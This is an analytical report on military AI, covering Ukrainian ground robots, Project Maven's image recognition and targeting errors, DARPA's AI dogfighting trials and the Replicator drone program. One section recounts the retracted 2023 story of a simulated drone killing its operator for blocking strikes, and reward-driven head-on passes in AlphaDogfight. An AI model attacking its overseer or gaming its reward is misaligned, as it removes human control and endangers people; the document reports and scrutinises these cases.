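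Combat use is less common and gets most of the publicity. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. Later that year the brigade said a robot with a heavy machine gun had held a position for 45 days, though its crew had to pull it back about every two days to reload and service it. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, and that unmanned systems had taken an enemy position by themselves for the first time in the war. These claims all come from people with a reason to advertise success, and a "mission" can be a single supply run.

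Nearly all of these vehicles run by remote control. A driver in a shelter watches video from the robot over a radio link, a mobile network or a Starlink satellite terminal. Mobile and satellite links avoid some of the trouble the Uran-9 had with buildings and hills. A second operator often flies a drone overhead to see the route, and a mechanic maintains the vehicle, so the council's estimate of several people per vehicle still looks about right. Software helps with limited tasks, such as following a recorded path, returning to the start when the signal drops, or keeping a gun on a target, but a person normally decides when to shoot.

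## Project Maven and military image recognition

By 2014 the US Air Force was flying 65 drone patrols, and people had to watch the video. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), a podcast interview, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson described five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan argued that hiring 1,000 more analysts was not feasible, according to Trajectory's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017). The Pentagon's answer was Project Maven, which was meant to have software search the video, and Shanahan became its first director.

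Much of the public record on Project Maven comes from Manson's 2026 book. Kraus's review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), points out that Maven's budget is classified, that the program has been exempt from public records requests for years, and that Manson's sources may sometimes have given her a curated view.

### The memo of 2017

Marine Colonel Drew Cukor came up with the idea for Maven and ran it until 2021. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, asked for a demonstration, so one of Cukor's colleagues paid a startup $120,000 to train a program on unclassified drone video. The program put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, which impressed Work.

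On 26 April 2017, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work signed the founding memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The team's first task was narrow: to provide software that would assist drone video analysts, or automate part of their work, in the campaign against the Islamic State. The team would organize image labeling, find the computing power, and add algorithms to existing systems in 90-day sprints.

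Robert Work expected Project Maven to lighten the burden on analysts, produce more usable intelligence and improve decisions, but he gave no figures. Drew Cukor had the more specific goal of putting algorithms in a war zone by the end of the year, and a Department of Defense news article reported that they would start by detecting 38 classes of objects.

### How a detector learns

Maven's first algorithms were detectors, programs that mark where an object appears in a picture and name its type. A detector is a form of automation because it does one fixed task.

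People first go through thousands of pictures, draw a box around each object and label it. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labeled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book. Engineers then run the pictures through a neural network, which proposes boxes and labels and gives each a confidence score. A training program compares these proposals with the human labels and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, the engineers test the network on labeled pictures that were not used in training. They also choose the minimum score a detection needs to appear on the analyst's screen. A lower minimum shows more real objects but also more false alarms.

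"Accuracy" can mean either the share of vehicles a detector finds or the share of its marks that are correct. If a video contains 100 vehicles and the detector marks 80 of them along with 100 rocks and shadows, it has found 80 percent of the vehicles, but only 44 percent of its marks (80 of 180) are correct.

The test on held-out pictures is a fair guide to performance in the field only if the pictures there resemble those used in training. Engineers call a mismatch between the two distribution shift. A network recognizes a tank by whatever patterns went with the label "tank" in its training pictures, and these can include the color of the ground. Snow changes the background and hides outlines and tracks. A satellite photographs a vehicle from above, often in very few pixels, while a drone may film it from the side. An infrared camera records heat instead of color.

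Image recognition models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Benjamin Boudreaux, a RAND researcher, told the military news site The War Horse that it is very difficult to test such systems in every relevant environment.

DARPA's robot vehicle had a similar weakness in the 1980s, when shadows and patches of fresh asphalt confused its vision programs. Maven's engineers had a better remedy, since they could collect pictures from the new place and retrain the network. But they needed those pictures, and somebody had to notice that accuracy had dropped.

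### What the first users found

The team met its deadline by sending algorithms to Somalia in December 2017. An early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called the project a "frankly incredible success" and reported strong praise from users in military intelligence. According to Manson, however, special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. The two accounts may concern different users, but the main promise anyone could check was a delivery date, which the team could meet even if the software was useless.

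The operators later found, with a contractor's help, that the detections were sometimes useful. During one raid, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom the people watching the video had missed. More than half of the detections were still wrong.

| Published figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 80 percent | Identifying people, vehicles and types of building, a week into combat trials | Trajectory, from Defense One |
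| More than half wrong | Detections in early use | Kraus, from Manson's book |
| 70 percent, then 30 percent | Success rate in Afghanistan and in the Philippines | *Point, click, destroy*, from Manson's book |
| 60 percent against 84 percent | Objects identified by Maven and by human analysts | Bloomberg |

The first figure comes from Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* and seems to contradict the second. Both could be true if the 80 percent was the share of real objects that the software found, as in the example of the 100 vehicles.

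Only the last row compares Maven with people. It comes from Bloomberg's 2024 reporting on tests in which analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. The commonly cited figure of about 30 percent in snow seems to come from the same reporting. *Point, click, destroy* confirms that the algorithms struggled with snow in Ukraine, but its 30 percent figure is for the Philippines.

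The comparison leaves out a lot, including how many false alarms each side raised and how long the analysts had for each picture. It also may not be the most important comparison, because a detector that is worse than an analyst can still be useful on the many images that no analyst would have had time to open. After trials in 2021, the general in charge of North American air defense said that nobody was analyzing 98 percent of the data from certain early warning systems.

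### The Maven Smart System

Cukor wanted to move from dots on a video to a digital map of the battlefield, where an officer could click a dot, take its coordinates and attack the target. He had hoped Google would build it, but Google decided in 2018 not to renew its Maven contract after employees protested. The data-analysis company Palantir built it instead, and it became the Maven Smart System. The system combines feeds from many sources, 179 by one recent public count, and shows the detections on a map. It also passes strike requests through the chain of command and stores damage assessments.

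The 18th Airborne Corps developed the software for artillery in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began in late 2020 and had been held at least ten times when Army Times published *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Soldiers practiced finding, approving and attacking targets, first in simulations and then with live ammunition against practice targets. The software changed every 90 days in response to their complaints.

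The best study of the exercises is *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise in June 2023. She reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war.

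That hundredfold reduction in staff deserves some caution. Probasco was studying how the corps built the system, so she doesn't give the number of targets each cell handled or the errors each made. The comparison is between exercises and a real war. Engineers from the companies worked beside the soldiers, much as contractors helped the Navy maintain the F/A-18 during its trials. The soldiers and company employees she interviewed had built the system together and were proud of it.

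Image recognition may account for only part of the labor saved. Before Maven, the Army staff who coordinate artillery had no easy access to satellite images, and much of the process of requesting and approving a strike was manual. Software that put the images and the approvals on one screen would save a lot of labor even with mediocre image recognition.

Probasco also found that operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. In one case they traced the problem to a change in the weather and worked with the developers to improve the algorithm. Unlike Patriot crews in 2003, these users knew roughly when to distrust the system, but they were specialists working alongside its developers.

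The Army wanted a unit to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets it chose and those it dismissed. If all 20 people in the cell did nothing but decide, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Ukraine and Iran

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps sent people to Europe to help find Russian targets. The algorithms had not been adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, and they had trouble with tanks whose turrets had been blown off. The team gathered more satellite images and asked companies such as Microsoft and Amazon to retrain the algorithms overnight, partly on pictures of the long Russian column outside Kyiv. By May the corps was regularly sending the Ukrainians locations, which it called "points of interest" to avoid the word "target." It sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest.

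This is good evidence that engineers can correct distribution shift quickly when they have plenty of new pictures. It is weaker evidence of accuracy, because the counts don't show how many of the points were really Russian equipment or how many the Ukrainians hit.

The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 involved many more targets. Manson said American forces struck 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). According to GZERO Media (2026), the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added general-purpose language models to it, and 5,000 afterwards.

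These figures are official or come from a well-informed reporter, and all indicate that Maven made targeting much faster. But like the truck counts in Laos, they are limited because they measure how much the organization did, so a strike on the wrong building raises the total as much as a strike on the right one.

Manson told GZERO Media that the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to verify what they approve. One officer described approving the algorithm's conclusions as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Manson was also told that good safeguards can keep errors down, but she told NPR (2026) that this claim needs continual testing.

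### Errors in targeting

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, reconstructs an October 2019 strike in Syria. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two farm workers on their way home from an olive press and blew off a third man's arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review.

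If this account is right, the detector correctly found a vehicle, as it was trained to do. It could not tell who was inside, so even a perfect score on an image recognition test would not have prevented the deaths.

Shabibi also found that American strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there, and found no evidence that it reduced harm. The timing is weak evidence that Maven caused the increase. The Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* notes that policy changes also contributed, and the number of strikes that used Maven is still classified.

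The worst known case is the strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab on the first day of the 2026 war, when two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, although Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported in July that members of Congress wanted it released. The known details come from officials who spoke to Bloomberg, and Erfan (2026) summarizes their account in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. That headline is too simple, because the officials listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts along with overreliance on AI.

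The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), cites American reports that the military had classified the site of an Iranian primary school as a military facility years before the school was attacked. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a soccer field. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence.

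This was a misjudgment of what the system did, and image recognition was probably not to blame. Some operators at Central Command apparently assumed that the computer would catch the analysts' mistakes, whereas the Patriot's testers before 2003 had assumed that operators would catch the computer's. How much Maven contributed remains disputed. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, while the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, and both accounts could be true.

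### Status and spending in 2026

Maven has kept growing despite the errors. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the Pentagon also uses it for logistics, readiness and budgeting.

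The Pentagon's first contract with Palantir for the Maven Smart System, in May 2024, had a ceiling of $480 million over five years. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request includes more than $1.5 billion to give more people access to the system. The memo concerns another $244 million for Palantir services that the Pentagon has not specified, so that amount should not be added to Maven's cost.

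### Overrated, repurposed or unmeasured

Maven was somewhat overrated at first, when people called it a success even though some of its users had unplugged it. It later improved a great deal, but that doesn't justify the early praise, because much of the later success came from a different product. Robert Work had ordered help for analysts watching drone video, and the Pentagon ended up with a targeting and data system for the whole military, in which the image detector is one component. According to Manson, a version of the detector meant to run on the drones themselves has so far done poorly.

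Maven's speed is well documented, but the public has only a few percentages from tests and early use to judge its accuracy in combat, and no official error rate for any war. The Pentagon may have better figures that it keeps secret, but some insiders still misunderstood Maven, expecting it to detect outdated data.

Maven was also used in several wars before it became a regular program. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Smart System a formal program by the end of September, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The order came nine days into the war with Iran. Feinberg wrote that the change would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards," and he allowed officials to adjust the schedule if any step delayed delivery to the troops.

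## AI dogfights and the drones that fly beside fighters

Project Maven's software marks targets for people to attack. DARPA wanted software that could fly the aircraft, and in 2019 it started the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program to develop it. The test problem was the dogfight, a close-range fight between fighter planes. Dogfighting software is autonomous because it chooses its own maneuvers against an opponent whose moves nobody can list in advance. DARPA also hoped that dogfighting would win over pilots, who have to master it before they go on to more complicated missions.

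### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA began with a contest in a simulator. Eight teams, ranging from large defense contractors to a four-person firm, had less than a year to prepare (DARPA, *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis*, 2020). The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and ran the contest. The laboratory staged it like a video game tournament, with expert commentators in a studio, and streamed the finals on 18–20 August 2020 (DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022).

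Both finalists, Heron Systems and Lockheed Martin, used reinforcement learning. A program trained this way tries actions in the simulator, receives points for useful results, and adjusts itself over many thousands of fights to earn more points.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree-wide cone extending from its nose. No simulated bullet had to travel that distance. Damage built up twice as fast at 1,000 feet as at 2,000. A pilot or program lost by taking too much damage or by dropping below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

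Heron beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final. It then won all five fights against a pilot with the call sign Banger, who never hit its aircraft. Banger, who flew in a virtual reality headset, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Air Force's course for weapons instructors. Lockheed Martin's program also beat a graduate of the course 5–0, so the result did not depend on one company's software.

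The conditions favored the software. The simulator gave each program the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft fifty times a second, with no sensor error. The laboratory tried to give Banger the same information, but he had to read it from a display while steering. Justin Mock, a weapons school graduate who helped host the event, called the program's aim "superhuman." According to Aviation Today (2020), he added that no one has such perfect information in real combat. The fights also allowed only guns, not missiles.

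Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that Banger started out following Air Force training rules, which forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other. Heron's program, which had never learned such habits, flew straight at its opponents while firing and sometimes passed within 100 feet of them, according to Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. In a real fight, a pilot who destroyed an enemy that close might fly into the wreckage. Banger changed his tactics and lasted longer in each round, so five fights may have been too few to show how well he could adapt.

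The Lockheed Martin team also found that tiny numerical differences could turn a win into a loss for its program. The same software gave answers that differed by about a millionth on different graphics chips, and those differences accumulated 50 times a second. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places. But real sensors make much larger errors, and the contest did not test how the programs would cope with them.

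Even so, the result was good evidence that software could learn within a year to point a simulated jet more accurately than an expert pilot, though it was almost no help in judging whether software could find or identify an enemy or fight with missiles.

### What people made of the 5–0 score

Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the program for DARPA, was careful to say that the software had consistently beaten a pilot "in this limited environment." According to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), he also said that simulation is "doomed to succeed" and that Heron's program might have exploited some quirk of the simulator. He thought even a perfect system would take about 10 years to put into a fighter like the F-16.

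Others were less careful. David Honey, DARPA's acting deputy director, said in the speech that opened the finals, before Banger had flown, that the tools were "now ready" for weapons designers to use.

In September 2020 Defense Secretary Mark Esper accurately said the "resounding victory" proved that algorithms could beat people "in virtual dogfights." He then promised "a real-world competition" between full-size aircraft in 2024. When Breaking Defense asked DARPA about this for *AI To Fly In Dogfight Tests By 2024*, the agency's spokesperson avoided the word "competition" and described the flights as experiments in teamwork between pilots and software. Program slides from 2021, available through the defense industry association NDIA, quoted Esper under the claim that the contest "proves AI outperforms human in aspects of air combat."

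*AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the score as 15–0, but Heron's own score was 5–0. The higher figure may combine several matches, since each of the top four teams could play a weapons school graduate. The paper also concludes that machines can far outperform people "in command and control," meaning the direction of forces. The contest did not test that, because each program flew a single aircraft and directed no others.

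Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directed a laboratory on people and automation at Duke University, called the trials "totally AI theater," according to FedScoop's *AI beat a fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight*. She suspected that DARPA had chosen dogfighting because it looked exciting and was fairly easy to program. Ian McCulloh, a data scientist at the consulting firm Accenture, thought her explanation was too simple, because a visible win would encourage other research. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take on AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a Navy squadron commander advised pilots to focus on the advantages an AI pilot would have rather than on the artificial rules.

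Cummings was right that the contest was partly a show, since DARPA wanted to attract new companies and earn pilots' respect. But unlike most staged demonstrations, it also compared eight programs fairly, under the same rules.

### The X-62A

DARPA had planned to try the software on small unmanned aircraft next, but it skipped that stage and went straight to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that a computer could fly it. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) says this saved a year or more. In December 2022, software from four developers flew the jet over Edwards Air Force Base in California against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who by then managed ACE, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulator results.

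Unlike the real jet, the simulated one could not break. Hefron later said that software had consistently beaten pilots in simulations that included no rules against overloading the airframe, and that the team added such rules before the live dogfights. In 2020, Air & Space Forces Magazine had reported that Heron's program stayed within the F-16's limits on G-forces. Both statements could be true if they concern different simulations, or if G-forces were only one of the loads that mattered.

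In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a piloted F-16. The crews started with defensive maneuvers, then flew offensive ones, and finished with the jets flying nose to nose. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, an officer at the Air Force Test Pilot School said in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* gives a higher speed, Mach 2. Both are presumably the speed at which the jets closed on each other.

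The X-62A carried safety pilots, who switched between the competing programs in the air and could take over at any time. Hefron said they never had to take over during the 21 flights before the dogfights, and Edwards Air Force Base said the same of the dogfights themselves. That is encouraging, but 21 flights is a small sample. If the pilots had a one in ten chance of needing to take over on each flight, they would still complete 21 flights without doing so about 11 percent of the time.

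| Date | Aircraft | Opponent | How the software located the opponent | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Simulated F-16 | One pilot in a headset | The simulator supplied it | 5–0 |
| December 2022 | X-62A | Simulated aircraft | The computer supplied it | No major problems |
| September 2023 | X-62A | F-16 with a pilot | The opponent's jet sent it | "Performed well in general" |

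In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, Search (2025), an Air Force test pilot who specializes in remotely piloted aircraft, explains that the software on the X-62A got its data about the opponent from the other aircraft instead of from sensors. An opponent's state takes fewer than 100 numbers to describe, while real sensors may produce megabits of data every second, some of it wrong. The flights tested whether software could handle a real jet safely, but the software was still given its opponent's state, which had been its biggest advantage in the simulator.

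DARPA announced the dogfights in April 2024, seven months after they took place, but its *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) gives no scores. Officials told reporters that the win–loss record was secret for national security reasons, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Hefron added that asking who had won missed the purpose, which was to learn how to test such software safely. That is a reasonable description of a research flight, but it was also a convenient answer because Hefron could not disclose the score.

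A few weeks later Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2024) quoted military operators as saying that some versions of the software were already beating human pilots, after about two dozen dogfight flights. After his flight, Kendall said he would trust the software to decide whether to launch weapons. The flights that the Air Force has described do not support that much trust. They tested maneuvering, with simulated weapons, against an aircraft already designated as the opponent. Deciding whether to fire also requires identifying whether an aircraft is an enemy, a task at which the Patriot failed in 2003. Kendall may have seen secret results that bear on this, but a successful ride does not show that the software can do it.

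*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes September 2024 flight tests of software that overrides commands that would take the jet past its safety limits. The software passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A person was flying, so the results do not directly show how well the software would restrain an AI pilot. In 2026 Lockheed Martin said it had tested missile-evasion AI on the X-62A and had sent software updates to the jet within hours. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) also reports that Raytheon has a contract to give the jet a radar, which could let its software start finding opponents for itself.

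### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023, between the X-62A's first AI flights and its first dogfights, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in Britain about a simulated drone that killed its human operator because the operator sometimes refused it permission to destroy targets. The Royal Aeronautical Society published a summary of the talk, and the story spread quickly, helped by headlines such as The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator in Air Force Test*.

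No such simulation had taken place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* recounts that on 2 June the society added a notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. Hamilton said, "We've never run that experiment." Stratton and Kehrt still opened an article on military AI policy with the story, although they told readers about the correction.

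People had good reason to believe the story that week because it came from the officer responsible for testing AI. The correction matters because a real simulation would have been evidence that a particular training method had produced this behavior. A thought experiment can only explain why one might, since a program that earns points for destroying targets would gain by removing anyone who gets in the way. Whether it would do so depends on details missing from the story, such as whether the designers made it possible to shoot the operator and deducted points for doing it.

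AlphaDogfight had already produced a real but much milder example. Heron's program learned to make head-on passes because they won fights, though Air Force rules forbid such passes in training. DeMay and colleagues warned that developers who add extra rewards to speed up learning often encourage unintended behavior.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force wants uncrewed jets, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly beside its F-22, F-35 and future F-47 fighters. In April 2024 it chose Anduril and General Atomics to build and flight-test prototypes. General Atomics flew its first one 15 months after getting its contract, according to GovCon Wire. On 17 June 2026, four months ahead of schedule, the Air Force gave both companies contracts for both final development and production. They are to build more than 150 aircraft through 2029, according to Forecast International's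 *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones* (2026). The service has talked of eventually having more than 1,000.

The Air Force ordered the aircraft before choosing the software that will control them on missions. DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026) reports that Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to be the software's main supplier. Shield AI was one of the four developers whose programs flew the X-62A in 2022.

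The plan to divide work between pilot and software goes back to ACE. Javorsek described the pilot as a "battle manager" who would supervise several aircraft while software handled tactical tasks such as dogfighting. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* calls the new aircraft "semi-autonomous." Under the Pentagon's official definition, a person would choose the targets, but the magazine may be using the word more loosely, so the article does not establish how much the pilot will decide.

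Buying the aircraft first is a form of concurrency, but it is easier to justify here than it was with the Sergeant York. The Air Force has separated the software from the airframe, so it can replace disappointing software without rebuilding the jet. ACE engineers learned to load new software from a laptop beside the aircraft, and sometimes after takeoff. Still, the Sergeant York's radar trouble was also partly a software problem, and Ford never solved it. If the autonomy software falls short, the Air Force could own 150 good airframes that need much more attention from busy fighter pilots than planned.

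Search's paper explains why the software might fall short. In combat, warning receivers report threats that are not there, and infrared sensors lose aircraft that don't stand out against the sky. An enemy can also jam satellite navigation, leaving a jet to rely on instruments whose position estimate can drift by 0.8 nautical miles or more in an hour. Search described the gap as of 2025, and the companies may have narrowed it since. The Air Force has been modifying more F-16s under its VENOM program, partly so that AI can learn from the sensors fighters actually carry.

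### Whether the steps kept beliefs in line

Testing in stages seems to have helped the people who ran it. Javorsek and Hefron mostly described accurately what each stage had tested, and neither promised a date for an AI fighter pilot in combat. The schedule was also fairly realistic. In 2020 DARPA expected the first one-on-one live dogfights in early 2023, and they took place that September. In the 1980s, by contrast, DARPA's robot vehicle had to perform in public on fixed dates, and its engineers ended up building for the next public demonstration.

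Honey, Kendall and the CNAS article were further from the tests, and all drew conclusions about abilities that the published trials had not covered. Secrecy makes such claims hard to correct. The 2020 simulator match is the only result with a full public score, so people still cite it, although the live flights are better evidence. Officials with access to the secret results may have a much more accurate picture, and the Air Force may have run harder tests than it has announced.

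The steps also did not include certifying that an aircraft controlled by machine learning is safe to fly, which will matter for the new aircraft. In April 2024 Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said there was still no way to do this.

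## Replicator and the Navy's uncrewed vessels

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, promised that the Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, by August 2025 at the latest. The effort, which she called Replicator, was meant to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops with machines that would fly, sail and drive and be cheap enough to lose in large numbers.

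### How Hicks set the goal

*Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026), a history of the program that Hicks wrote with her speechwriter, describes a small group that began working on the idea in June 2023 under the name "The Thing." Michael Horowitz, an official in the Pentagon's policy office, and his team knew a lot about the drones and software that the services were already paying for. The group concluded from this that fielding thousands of drones within two years was ambitious but realistic.

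Hicks announced the number of drones before anyone had chosen the systems. She also left the subject out of the memo she circulated around the department, because she had seen officials water down or delay other leaders' ideas. The group consulted trusted people in each service, but most of those who would have to buy the drones had no chance to question the figure.

Outsiders questioned Replicator within weeks. The military analyst Bill Greenwalt told a House subcommittee in October 2023 that the Pentagon's buying system was "simply not capable" of meeting the timeline except in very limited circumstances. CNAS (2023) testified that the department had often struggled to work quickly at scale. Both doubts concerned purchasing rather than how well the machines could act on their own.

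Congress made Replicator's schedule harder to meet. The program was to cost about $1 billion over two years, but lawmakers passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. A separate law provided $500 million for this kind of system in July 2025, the month before the deadline.

### Delivered, on contract and on track

The first systems reached troops in May 2024. The most informative public count came from T. S. Allen, an Army officer who directed the first phase of Replicator at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. He left around June 2025 and said at a Brookings event that August that his team had delivered "hundreds of drones" and put thousands more on contract (transcript, *Replicator and Beyond*, 2025). The rest were still in production, so he considered it "sort of mission accomplished."

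| When | Who | Statement | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Hicks | "On track to meet our stated goal" | A forecast, seven months ahead |
| June 2025 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | "Enormous strides toward" fielding multiple thousands | Progress, and plans for thousands more |
| August 2025 | Allen | Hundreds delivered, thousands on contract | The position when he left, around June |
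| January 2026 | Congressional Research Service | Only hundreds fielded by summer 2025 | One former official's account |

These statements conflict less than they seem to. Hegseth told senators that Replicator had made strides toward a goal. That would be true if troops had received a few hundred drones, though a senator could easily have inferred a larger number. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) attributes its figure to a former defense official and links to the event where Allen spoke, so the figure is probably Allen's. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, described the same hundreds of drones as "major progress."

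Sources other than Allen offer some support for the figure. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* reports that several current and former officials also suggested hundreds. The Washington Times (2025) wrote that the exact number is classified but seems to have been in the hundreds at the deadline. Asked about the program's status, a defense official told DefenseScoop only that the administration was ensuring a "successful transition" of proven capabilities.

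Allen's count ends about two months before the deadline. If "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, manufacturers would have had to deliver more than 1,000 systems in those two months, after delivering fewer than 1,000 in the previous thirteen. That is possible if production was speeding up, but no official has said that it happened. Hicks and Sherman write that they "cannot say for sure" whether the Pentagon met the goal, and that it may have done so since. The public evidence supports the conclusion that the Pentagon clearly missed the goal in August 2025. It also supports Allen's statement that many more systems were on order, but an order shows only that the Pentagon has committed the money.

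### Why the software was harder than the drones

Hicks set her goal as a number of machines, so her staff concentrated on hardware. Aditi Kumar, DIU's deputy director at the time, said at the Brookings event that "we all went to hardware" and that the real challenge turned out to be the software. A commander who receives thousands of drones needs a way to direct them without assigning a pilot to each.

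Suppose a commander has 40 aircraft from three manufacturers and 10 boats from a fourth, and wants them to find a ship. Each type has its own controls, radio and way of reporting what it detects. The coordinating software has to work with all of them, combine their reports into one picture, identify reports of the same ship, divide up the search area, and reassign the work when a drone is lost. If jamming cuts the links, each drone has to continue using an estimate of what the others are doing.

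The problem also grows faster than the fleet. Ten machines form 45 pairs that could collide or duplicate each other's work, and 50 machines form 1,225. Kumar said the difficulty rises sharply at around 30 systems. She also said the department was "not there yet" with fleets of one type or of mixed types.

DIU could speed up the purchase of a drone already in production, such as the Switchblade 600, but it had no comparable starting point for the coordinating software. Allen's team spent about six months just gathering test and operational data scattered around the department. No one service was the obvious owner of the software, because it had to work for all of them, and Kumar said the Pentagon still needed to decide who would maintain it.

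The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that several Replicator systems had failed in testing (summarized in DroneXL, 2025). The newspaper's unnamed sources said that in a 2024 exercise in the Pacific, drones from different manufacturers, linked by Anduril's software, sometimes struggled to coordinate when they were out of the operator's sight.

The newspaper also reported that three of the dozen or so systems were unfinished or existed only as concepts when officials chose them. Hicks had said in 2024 that Replicator saved time by running approvals in parallel, and that this was different from building fighter jets before their design is finished. Kumar was more candid, saying that DIU knowingly bet on new systems from new companies, and that some would not be ready within two years. That is a sensible way to build up an industry, but it makes it harder to keep a promise to deliver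 thousands of systems by a set date.

Even if the Pentagon had delivered every system on time, the number delivered would have shown little about autonomy. A drone steered by a person counted as much toward the total as one that could find a ship by itself, and the Journal's sources said some of the chosen platforms needed extensive work before they could operate autonomously.

### Whether Replicator was about drones

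Hicks and Sherman answer the critics by writing that Replicator "was never just about buying drones." They say its larger aim was to show the Pentagon how to buy new technology quickly, using drones as the example.

Officials had this aim from the start. The charter that Hicks signed on the day of the announcement called each 18-month effort a way to identify and solve "key systemic barriers," and the name referred partly to a process that officials could repeat. There is also some evidence of faster buying. Officials matched military needs to specific systems by December 2023, a step that Hicks and Sherman say normally takes one to two years. More than 30 companies won contracts, and three-quarters of them were not traditional defense contractors.

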